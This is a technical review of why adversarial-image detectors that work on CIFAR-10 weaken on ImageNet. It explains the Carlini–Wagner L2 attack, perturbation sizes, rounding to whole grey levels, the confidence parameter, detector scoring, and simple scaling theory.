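# Detecting adversarial images on ImageNet: why detectors that work on CIFAR-10 weaken, and the part played by the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

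## Adversarial images, detectors and the two datasets

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, takes the colour values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. A detector runs before or beside the classifier and marks each picture as clean or adversarial. Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors and have tested most of them on small images, above all those in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. Many detectors that do well on CIFAR-10 reportedly miss more attacks or raise more false alarms on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack (CW2) has a reputation for defeating several of these detectors.

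### Adversarial images and the size of a change

The best-known adversarial image shows a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the colour values of an ImageNet photograph by 0.007, or about one step on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which reproduces the example, reports that the network's classification changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%. The effect depends on the direction of the change, and random changes do not produce it. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out that classifiers get adversarial images wrong far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger.

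The perturbation, written δ, is the altered image minus the original, value by value. Two measures of its size recur throughout the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both:

- L2 size, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation;
- L∞ size, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.

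Two perturbations can have the same L2 size but very different L∞ sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes every one by one grey level, or 1/255, the L∞ size is about 0.004 and the L2 size about 0.22. Changing a single value by 55 grey levels gives almost the same L2 size, but an L∞ size 55 times as large. Papers use different units, so a limit of 8 in one and 0.031 in another can both mean 8 grey levels. Neither measure matches human eyesight exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but a perturbation that is small by either one is usually hard to see. In their most extreme ImageNet case, they changed a network's classification by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

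### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

Attacks fall into two families according to what the attacker fixes in advance. In a fixed-budget attack the attacker sets a limit ε and looks for the most damaging picture within it. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, simplified a little, the task is to

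maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the original picture, y its true label and L a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The limit is most often on the L∞ size, so that every value may change by up to ε. Four attacks of this kind come up again and again:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which moves each value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.
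- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that step at a smaller size and clips the picture after each round, so that no value ends up more than ε from where it began.
- PGD, or projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test, runs the same kind of repeated step from random starting points inside the permitted region.
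- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two other attacks, FAB and Square, and leaves the tester no settings to tune.

A minimum-norm attack has no budget. The attacker wants the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x).

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the smallest change that alters a picture's label by treating the classifier as linear around the current picture, stepping to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeating until the label flips. CW2 also looks for a small change, minimising its L2 size together with a term that is lower when the label is wrong. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which introduced a detector that later work often uses for comparison, says CW2 finds smaller perturbations than any earlier attack.

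The difference between the families is considerable for a detector. FGSM applies the full permitted change to every picture, even when a far smaller one would have fooled the classifier, and Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed for speed, not to find minimal changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the excess by dividing the L2 size of each perturbation by the L2 size of the picture, with FGSM's ε set to the lowest value that fooled the classifier on 90% of pictures. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average ratio was 0.12 for FGSM and 0.023 for DeepFool, a factor of five. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the averages were 0.047 and 0.0019, a factor of about 25. A detector tuned on FGSM pictures is therefore tuned to a much stronger trace than DeepFool leaves, and on these figures the mismatch is worse on ImageNet. The two networks differ in more than their training pictures,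 though, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the dataset.

### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each picture and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. They differ in how they compute the score. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), separates supervised detectors, which are trained on examples of attacks, from unsupervised ones, which use only clean pictures. A supervised detector may be a second network that learns to tell clean pictures from attacked ones. An unsupervised detector may blur the picture or reduce its colours and check whether the classifier's output changes, or it may check whether the activity inside the network resembles what ordinary training pictures produce.

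The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the detector flags. Attacks can fail. Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of their methods guarantees a wrong label, and at small ε FGSM only halved the accuracy of their ImageNet classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues leave failed attacks out of the count because an image that the classifier still labels correctly has done no harm. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

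To avoid choosing a threshold, many papers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random adversarial image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. A detector that scores 90% of adversarial images above every clean image, but cannot tell the other 10% from clean ones, has an AUC of 0.95 and catches about 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector that scores 5% of clean images above every adversarial image, and ranks everything else correctly, also has an AUC of 0.95 but catches no attacks at that rate.

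Accuracy, the share of all pictures that the detector classifies correctly, has a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) observe that a detector with 60% accuracy might be very useful if all its errors are missed attacks, but useless if most are false alarms. They ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

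Their insistence on a rate as low as 1% makes sense because attacks are likely to be rare. If a service receives 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are adversarial, a detector with a detection rate of 90% flags 90 of the attacks. With a false positive rate of 4%, it also flags 3,996 of the 99,900 clean pictures, so only 2.2% of its alarms are true. With a false positive rate of 14.6%, the false alarms rise to about 14,585 and the true share drops to 0.6%. For even half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. An increase in false alarms between one dataset and another can therefore make a detector much less useful even if its detection rate stays the same.

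### What the attacker knows

All of these scores depend on what the attacker knows about the detector. An oblivious attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. An adaptive attacker knows the detector, including its internal parameters, and tries to fool both it and the classifier, typically by adding a term to the attack's objective that shrinks as the detector becomes less likely to flag the image. Carlini and Wagner call these "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge" attackers. They also describe an attacker in between, who knows the type of detector and how it was trained but has no copy of it. This attacker trains a substitute detector, makes images that fool it, and relies on those images to fool the real detector too.

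"Oblivious" refers only to the attacker's knowledge of the detector. The attacker may still know everything about the classifier, and in most published tests does. Carlini and Wagner consider this the weakest attacker, which any serious detector should catch, and argue that a detector that fails against it will also fail harder tests. Yet much of the evidence comparing datasets, including the experiments of Aldahdooh and colleagues, uses this attacker. High scores in such tests show that a detector recognises the usual output of known attacks, but not that it is secure.

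### CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet

In this literature, ImageNet nearly always means the 1,000-class subset made for a yearly recognition contest, not the full collection of some 14 million pictures. Its photographs vary in size, and software usually scales and crops them to 224 × 224 pixels before they reach the classifier. Each pixel has three colour values, so each picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

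| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 224 × 224 (usual input) |
| Colour values per picture | 3,072 | 12,288 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Training pictures | 50,000 | about 100,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Training pictures per class | 5,000 | 500 | 732 to 1,300 |

galilai-group's *Tiny ImageNet* page describes Tiny-ImageNet as a subset of the contest pictures shrunk to 64 × 64. It is popular because experiments on it take far less computation, but it is no substitute for ImageNet. Its resolution is much closer to CIFAR-10's, with about a twelfth of ImageNet's values per picture, and it has only a fifth of the classes. Shrinking the pictures that far also removes fine detail that might hide or reveal a small perturbation. Results reported "on ImageNet" may come from either ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet, so readers have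 to check.

Moving a detector from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet simultaneously changes the image resolution, the number of classes, the variety and noise of the photographs, and the accuracy of the classifier.

The table understates the difference between the two sets of classes, because ImageNet's classes are also closer to one another. CIFAR-10 has one class for dogs, and Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes its ten classes as completely mutually exclusive. Neither the automobile class nor the truck class includes pickup trucks. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog. Kurakin and colleagues remark that an ImageNet attack that only pushes a picture off its correct label may just swap one breed of sled dog for another. Such a swap is harder to spot for a detector that looks for odd jumps between labels, and the predicted label of a clean picture may also shift between similar breeds without any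 attack.

ImageNet's photographs are also messier than CIFAR-10's. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, gathered them from Flickr and other search engines and encouraged the people checking them to accept pictures regardless of clutter, the number of objects or how much of the object was hidden. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016), which compares ImageNet with earlier collections such as CIFAR-10, also notes that its objects can be partly hidden, cut off or small. Few of the labels are wrong, though. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five errors. The variety among clean pictures may make it harder to define what an abnormal one looks like.

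Classifiers are also less accurate on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used had test errors of 11.5% and 22.6%, and their two ImageNet networks had errors of 31.3% and 42.6%. Aldahdooh and colleagues' classifiers had 89.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65% on Tiny-ImageNet. Newer networks do better on all three datasets, but many detectors rely on the classifier's outputs, which are poorer evidence when the classifier is unsure. The network usually changes too. Aldahdooh and colleagues used a small eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a much deeper one, DenseNet201, for Tiny-ImageNet. A drop in a detector's score from one dataset to another could come from one or more of these changes.

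### The question

Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that several detectors that worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, did much worse on CIFAR-10. They suggested that harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary as defences improved. Recent papers still differ in whether they test on ImageNet. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests on nothing harder than Tiny-ImageNet. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes ImageNet and reports accuracy and AUC mostly between 0.98 and 0.99 over six attacks, but it leaves one rival detector out of that comparison because preparing it for ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

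Scores that high make it uncertain whether detectors generally do worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and that has to be settled before anyone can say which of the four changes would cause such a gap. A failure to detect CW2 on ImageNet is also hard to interpret, because the cause may be the image size or a weakness against very small perturbations on any dataset, including CIFAR-10.

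## The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and the size of its changes

CW2 turns the search for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label into a problem that ordinary gradient descent can solve. Because the attack minimizes the perturbation, the changes are very small and the finished image lies very close to the boundary between two labels.

### How the attack works

The attacker picks a target label t and looks for the shortest δ that makes the classifier answer t. A picture either meets that condition or fails it, so the condition alone gives an optimiser no direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a loss f that falls to zero or below when the classifier answers t, and minimise

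‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ).

The constant c sets the weight of the label against the length of the perturbation. The loss is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ),

where x′ is the altered picture and Z(x′)ᵢ is its logit for label i, the raw score that the network computes before turning scores into probabilities. The difference inside the formula is the lead of the strongest rival label over the target.

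Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 9 for "dog", 6 for "cat" and 2 for "truck", and the attacker wants "cat". "Dog" leads "cat" by 3, so f = 3. As the attack alters the picture, the lead shrinks, and f reaches 0 when the two logits are equal. If the confidence parameter κ is 0, f can fall no further, so the attack can lower the total only by shrinking δ, and it settles on a picture that has only just crossed the boundary. If κ is 5, f keeps falling until "cat" leads by 5.

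This loss uses logits, although some surveys describe it as a function of the softmax probabilities. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes it correctly, and Carlini and Wagner's own code, *nn robust attacks*, takes a version of the network without its softmax layer. When Carlini and Wagner tried the same margin formula on probabilities, using MNIST digits and random targets, they found an adversarial image in only 44% of cases, compared with 100% when they used logits.

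This is because the target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from the original picture to the adversarial one, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. A value of c large enough to get the search moving on the flat part is far too large on the steep part, where reaching the target label then outweighs keeping δ short. For one of the probability-based losses that Carlini and Wagner tried, c had to average a million. Working with logits also let CW2 defeat defensive distillation, a training method that made the logits roughly 100 times larger. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients vanished, which left earlier attacks with no gradient to follow.

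Colour values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping the picture after every step upsets optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, while clipping inside the objective creates flat regions where the search can get stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead write the altered picture as

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and search over w, which can take any value. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every colour value is legal automatically. To adjust w they use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Plain gradient descent gave equally good pictures but took longer.

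If c is too small, the length term dominates and the picture hardly changes. If it is too large, the attack succeeds with a longer perturbation than it needs. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but values above 1 gave worse pictures. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c that succeeds, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In their comparison of loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per picture. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum instead of the true one, so they also restart it from several random points near the original picture.

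### Perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Feature Squeezing* reports CW2 and FGSM perturbations for 100 images from each dataset. The classifier was a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet. The CW2 attacks targeted either the next label on the list or the label with the lowest predicted probability.

L2 sizes are hard to compare between pictures with different numbers of colour values. Dividing the L2 size by the square root of that number gives the root-mean-square change per value, a kind of average that counts large changes more heavily. For CW2 aimed at the next label, this is 0.288/√3,072 = 0.0052 on CIFAR-10, or 1.3 grey levels. On ImageNet it is 0.666/√150,528 = 0.0017, or 0.44 grey levels.

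| Attack and dataset | Mean L2 size | Grey levels per value | Pixels changed | Success rate | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW2, next label, CIFAR-10 | 0.288 | 1.3 | 77% | 100% | 10.4 |
| CW2, next label, ImageNet | 0.666 | 0.44 | 32% | 90% | 20.6 |
| CW2, least likely label, CIFAR-10 | 0.358 | 1.6 | 86% | 100% | 12.0 |
| CW2, least likely label, ImageNet | 1.027 | 0.67 | 54% | 97% | 29.1 |
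| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 4.0 | 99.7% | 85% | 0.02 |
| FGSM, ImageNet | 3.009 | 2.0 | 99.4% | 99% | 0.02 |

The L2 size of the CW2 perturbation is 2.3 times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but it is spread over 49 times as many values, so the change per value is a third of what it was on CIFAR-10. If the change per value had stayed the same, the L2 size would have risen sevenfold, to about 2.0.

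FGSM's figure also halves, but only because the experimenters set ε to about 4 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet, whereas CW2's sizes came from its optimisation. Even with the smaller ε, FGSM's perturbation on ImageNet was 4.5 times as long as CW2's, compared with 3 times on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's measurements with κ at 0 follow the same pattern. With random targets, the mean L2 size was 0.33 on a small CIFAR-10 network and 0.96 on Inception v3, an ImageNet network that takes 299 × 299 pixel pictures, or 1.5 and 0.47 grey levels per value. When the attack could end at whichever wrong label was easiest to reach, the sizes were 0.17 and 0.32, or 0.78 and 0.16 grey levels per value. Here too the networks differ as well as the datasets, but in both papers the change per value is much smaller on ImageNet.

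The choice of target label also greatly affects the size of the perturbation, particularly on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for the least likely label averaged 2.22 there, seven times the size of those for the easiest label. On CIFAR-10, perturbations for the hardest of the nine wrong labels were only three times the size of those for the easiest. Two papers that report results "against CW2 on ImageNet" may therefore have tested perturbations of very different sizes. A perturbation spread more thinly over a larger image is also not necessarily harder to detect, because the detector has more values to examine.

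### Rounding to whole grey levels

CW2 searches over continuous values, but an ordinary image file holds only whole grey levels, so saving the image rounds each change to the nearest whole level. If CW2 moves a value from 120 to 120.4, saving returns it to 120, whereas a move to 120.6 becomes 121. Most of a perturbation of 1.3 grey levels per value survives this rounding, but a good part of a 0.44-level perturbation is lost.

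*Feature Squeezing* rounded all its attacked pictures in this way. With the next label as the target, 77% of CIFAR-10 pixels still differed from the original and the attack never failed. On ImageNet, only 32% of pixels still differed and the attack succeeded 90% of the time. The paper gives no success rate before rounding, so blaming rounding for the failures is an inference. It is a reasonable one because the network classified exactly 10% of these pictures correctly. All ten failures had therefore returned to their true label rather than moved to a third label, as we'd expect if rounding had undone the change. Targeting the least likely label required a perturbation about 50% larger, and the success rate was 97%. With only 100 pictures in each test, some of the difference between 90% and 97% may be chance.

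Carlini and Wagner anticipated this problem. If rounding a picture undoes the attack, they change one value at a time by whole levels until the classifier gives the target label again. This repair never failed, and the 100% success rates they report, including those on ImageNet, are for pictures that have gone through this process. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored rounding, with some justification, since it has almost no effect on an FGSM attack that moves every value by a tenth of the full range, or about 25 grey levels.

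Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, call the usual definition of an attack incorrect because an attacker needs an image with integer pixel values. They note that on very vulnerable networks such as ResNet-18, simple rounding can remove so much of the perturbation that the image is no longer adversarial. They instead use a rounding method from their earlier work that keeps the image misclassified and the perturbation small.

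They tried CW2 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a newer classifier, EfficientNet-b0. It succeeded on 89.7% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly, with a mean L2 size of 97 grey levels, or a root-mean-square change of 0.25 per value. Any value that changes in these pictures changes by at least one whole level, so a perturbation of this size can change at most about 6% of the values (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

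Such sparse changes were still detectable. Bonnet and colleagues used SRNet, a network designed for steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, and trained it only on FGSM pictures. At a false positive rate of 5%, it flagged 94.5% of the CW2 pictures and 93.5% of the FGSM ones, although the FGSM perturbations had about three times the L2 size. Two older steganalysis methods flagged 69% and 84% of the CW2 pictures, so the detection rate depends heavily on the detector. The attacker in this test was oblivious to the detector, but the result is still good evidence that a minimal L2 size does not by itself hide a perturbation in a large photograph.

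Tests that skip the rounding may count attacks as successful that would fail once someone saved the picture. They may also make a detector look worse than it would be in use, by testing it on changes too faint to exist in an image file. But they can also make a detector look better than it is. If the clean pictures hold only whole grey levels and the attacked ones hold fractions, a trained detector may just learn to recognise fractions.

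*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) describes a detector that reduces the number of colours by sorting colour values into a few equal intervals, with six intervals giving the best results on ImageNet. Testing such a detector on unrounded images would also distort the results, because it would get credit for removing changes that saving the image to an ordinary file would have removed anyway. All these distortions of the results should be worse for CW2 on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because much more of the perturbation on ImageNet is smaller than half a grey level.

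### Closeness to the boundary and the confidence parameter

A minimal perturbation is hard to detect in the pixels, but the resulting adversarial image is fragile. At κ = 0 the target label scores only slightly higher than the next label, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* warns that any slight further change may reverse the result.

*Feature Squeezing* suggests how fragile CW2 pictures are. Reducing each colour value from 256 possible levels to 32 raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on CW2 pictures aimed at the next label from 0% to 40%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 10% to 68%, close to the network's 69.4% on clean pictures treated in the same way. (The 68% and 69.4% are not quite comparable, because the network had originally classified all the attacked pictures correctly.) Accuracy on FGSM pictures rose only from 15% to 17% on CIFAR-10 and from 1% to 2% on ImageNet.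 Detectors that blur a picture or reduce its colours rely on this kind of fragility.

An attacker can buy protection from such detectors by raising κ, at the price of a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner give no figures for size against κ, but their finding that logits change almost linearly allows a rough estimate. Suppose that the correct label leads the target by m in the clean picture, and that a perturbation of length d brings the two level. If the lead goes on changing at the same rate, a margin of κ in the target's favour takes a length of about

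d·(1 + κ/m).

With m = 10, setting κ to 10 would double the perturbation. The adversarial image would then lie about as far beyond the decision boundary as the original lay in front of it, so small alterations would be much less likely to restore the true label. But the larger perturbation would also be easier to detect in the pixels.

The perturbations in the table above already include some of this extra length. When two labels tie, neither can have a probability above 50%. Yet the networks gave the next-label target an average probability of 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on ImageNet, and the experimenters say they tuned their attacks for high confidence. They must have set κ above 0 or made an equivalent adjustment. The smallest perturbations that would fool these two networks are therefore smaller than 1.3 and 0.44 grey levels per value, and rounding would damage them more.

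Although the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of 76%, most of the adversarial ImageNet images returned to their original labels when the number of colour levels fell to 32. So a classifier can be highly confident about an image that is very close to the decision boundary.

Another reason for attackers to raise κ is that the resulting images are more likely to fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one, and counted how often the adversarial images fooled the other. The share rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network had been trained with defensive distillation, the share reached 100% only at a κ of 40. An attacker who has no copy of the classifier would therefore prefer a high κ, even though it leaves a stronger trace.

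The same κ can have different effects on different networks, because κ is measured in logits and the scale of the logits varies between networks. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the logits of a distilled network had an average total size of 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary one, so a lead of 20 is enormous for the ordinary network but slight for the distilled one. Using the same κ on a CIFAR-10 classifier and an ImageNet classifier therefore does not guarantee equally strong attacks. A detector may do well against CW2 at κ = 0 because the adversarial images are fragile, or at κ = 40 because the perturbation is larger, so a result that omits κ is hard to interpret.

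### The cost of the attack and its present rank

CW2 was much slower than FGSM. In the *Feature Squeezing* experiments, run on a desktop computer with a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card, CW2 took 10.4 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 20.6 for an ImageNet picture when the target was the next label. FGSM took 0.02 seconds on either dataset. At those speeds, attacking all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation pictures would have taken about twelve days with CW2 and 17 minutes with FGSM. An attacker altering one picture can easily wait 20 seconds, but the total time gives researchers a reason to test few pictures. With the 100 used here, a success rate of 90% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

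Later attacks find equally small or smaller perturbations in far fewer steps. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 42 implementations of L2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network per picture, counting forward and backward passes separately, and recorded the smallest perturbation any attack found for each picture. An attack's score measures how close it comes to these best results across all pictures, and an attack that always matches them scores 100%.

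DDN, an attack from 2019, led the L2 ranking on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It avoids the search over c by setting the length of the perturbation at each step, shortening it if the picture is already adversarial and lengthening it if not. Its average on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%. APGD, one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack, had the same average when the testers reran it with different values of ε to find the smallest that worked, so a fixed-budget attack can also be used as a minimum-norm attack.

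CW2 was outside the top five on both datasets. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, its best implementation scored 96.0%, close to the leaders' 98.9%, though nine other attacks did better. The gap was wider on some defended networks. On one with a certified defence, which gives a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations, the best CW2 score was 60.3%, while DDN reached 88.7%. CW2's absence from the ImageNet list is less informative, because Cinà and colleagues dropped some of the weaker implementations before those tests and reported only the leading attacks.

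The differences between versions of CW2 probably matter more to readers of detector papers than its rank. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the five implementations scored between 65.3% and 96.0%. The version in TorchAttacks, a popular software library, scored lowest. It stopped after about 200 forward passes and did slightly worse than DeepFool. Its perturbations are much larger than necessary, so catching them doesn't show that a detector can catch CW2 at its best.

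The ranking has two weaknesses. First, the team was ranking some of its own attacks. Rony is also an author of DDN, and other members designed FMN, another leading attack, although the scoring follows a fixed formula and the code is public. Second, the limit of 2,000 passes puts CW2 at a large disadvantage. Most implementations run 10,000 steps at each value of c by default, so the testers had to shorten them. AttackBench therefore shows which attack finds the smallest perturbation with limited computation. CW2 might come closer to the leaders with the 200,000 steps that Carlini and Wagner originally allowed, but few researchers would run it for that long on thousands of ImageNet photographs.

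## Theory: how image size should affect detection

CW2 needs a perturbation with two to three times the L2 norm on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values to spread it over. Whether this makes the attack easier or harder to detect depends on how the required perturbation and the evidence a detector can collect from it grow with n, the number of values in an image. Simple models give exact answers for both, though real images violate some of their assumptions.

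### The smallest perturbation that changes a label

Take a linear classifier with two labels. It computes a score

s(x) = w·x + b,

where x holds the n colour values, w holds one weight for each value and b is a constant. A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and for a given length it has the greatest effect when it points along w, where it changes the score by ‖w‖₂·‖δ‖₂. The shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero therefore has length

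‖δ‖₂ = |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

This formula does not contain n, so if the typical score and ‖w‖₂ are the same for larger images, the L2 size needed to flip the label is also the same. The root-mean-square change per value, ‖δ‖₂/√n, then shrinks as 1/√n. With a score of 1 and ‖w‖₂ = 1, the attacker needs a change of L2 size 1 on either dataset, which is a root-mean-square change of 4.6 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on ImageNet.

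This argument assumes that the score does not grow with n. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument for L∞ perturbations when they introduced FGSM. If the average weight has magnitude m, moving every value by ε changes the score by εmn, which grows with the size of the image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the score also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, so the relative effect of the perturbation does not change. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side. The L2 size needed to fool the classifier on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, almost in proportion to the side length, so the change per value stayed nearly the same.

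Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the argument differently. Engineers usually make a network's initial weights proportional in size to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron, so that the neuron's output stays on the same scale whatever n is. The effect of moving every value by ε is then proportional to ε·n/√n = ε√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of standard networks at the start of training, the L2 length of the gradient (the slope of each logit with respect to the colour values) does not depend on n, as in the linear example with ‖w‖₂ fixed. By this reasoning, a fixed change per value has seven times as much effect on an ImageNet network as on a CIFAR-10 one.

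The proof does not cover trained networks. It also excludes residual networks such as ResNet, although the researchers expect the same principles to apply to them. When they trained networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the √n growth persisted. Training on PGD attacks weakened and eventually removed it, but reduced accuracy. The growth therefore seems to come from how people ordinarily build and train networks, and does not inevitably follow from larger images.

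Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for limits that hold for every classifier. They treat a picture as a point in a cube with n dimensions, one for each colour value. In such a cube, any region that fills half the volume lies within a short distance of nearly everything else. Suppose that the pictures of one class are nowhere more than U times as dense as they would be if spread evenly through the cube, and that the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. Then the share of these pictures that the classifier either gets wrong or would get wrong after a change of L2 size ε is at least

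1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

This formula also does not contain n. For evenly spread pictures U is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for more than 99.9% of them at any image size. But real pictures are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. This makes U very large, and U can grow with resolution until the formula guarantees nothing. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to this line of work for that reason, and say that for image classification "higher resolution should help, not hurt". *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) similarly notes that the data may vary in far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

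Shafahi and colleagues accept much of this themselves. They prove that enlarging pictures by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies does not worsen the limits on the best possible classifier. If every classifier of the small pictures is vulnerable at L2 distance ε for some share of them, every classifier of the enlarged ones is vulnerable at distance bε for the same share, and the reverse also holds. A good classifier can average each block, which forces the attacker to change all the copies. In their account, the complexity of the pictures matters more. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have almost the same number of values as CIFAR-10 pictures (3,136 and 3,072) and the same number of classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without training on attacks.

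In theory, the L2 size an adversarial perturbation needs could stay the same from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, as for a network with its initial weights, or grow sevenfold, as for a classifier that uses the extra pixels well. In *Feature Squeezing*, the size grew 2.3-fold for CW2 attacks targeting the next label, 2.9-fold for those targeting the least likely label, and 3.1-fold for DeepFool, from 0.235 to 0.726. These figures lie between the two extremes but come from different networks and very different sets of photographs, so they do not establish a scaling law.

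### Detecting an unknown pattern in noise

The simplest model of how much evidence a detector can collect comes from radio. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a listener who takes n noisy readings and must decide whether someone is transmitting. The listener knows the strength of the noise but nothing about the signal, and measures the average power.

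In terms of pictures, suppose that a detector could subtract the true scene and keep only independent random noise with variance σ², plus the perturbation if there is one. It squares the n remaining values and averages them. For a clean picture the average has mean σ² and standard deviation σ²√(2/n). The perturbation raises the mean by ‖δ‖₂²/n. Measured in standard deviations, the detector's signal is therefore

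(‖δ‖₂²/n) / (σ²√(2/n)) = ‖δ‖₂² / (σ²√(2n)),

which grows as ‖δ‖₂²/√n.

An attack that changes every value by the same ε has ‖δ‖₂² = nε², so its signal grows as √n, or sevenfold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. If the L2 size stayed the same, the signal would fall to a seventh. The signal stays level if the L2 size grows as the fourth root of n, which is 2.6-fold between these datasets. CW2's measured L2 size grows by close to this factor, so its signal falls by about 24% when the target is the next label and rises by about 18% when the target is the least likely label.

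This calculation is an illustration and does not predict how any real detector will perform. Its result can also reverse depending on which networks are attacked. With DeepFool, which accepts any wrong label, the signal is 36% higher on ImageNet for the networks in *Feature Squeezing*. It is about 60% lower with the perturbation sizes that Carlini and Wagner measured on other networks for the easiest wrong label to reach.

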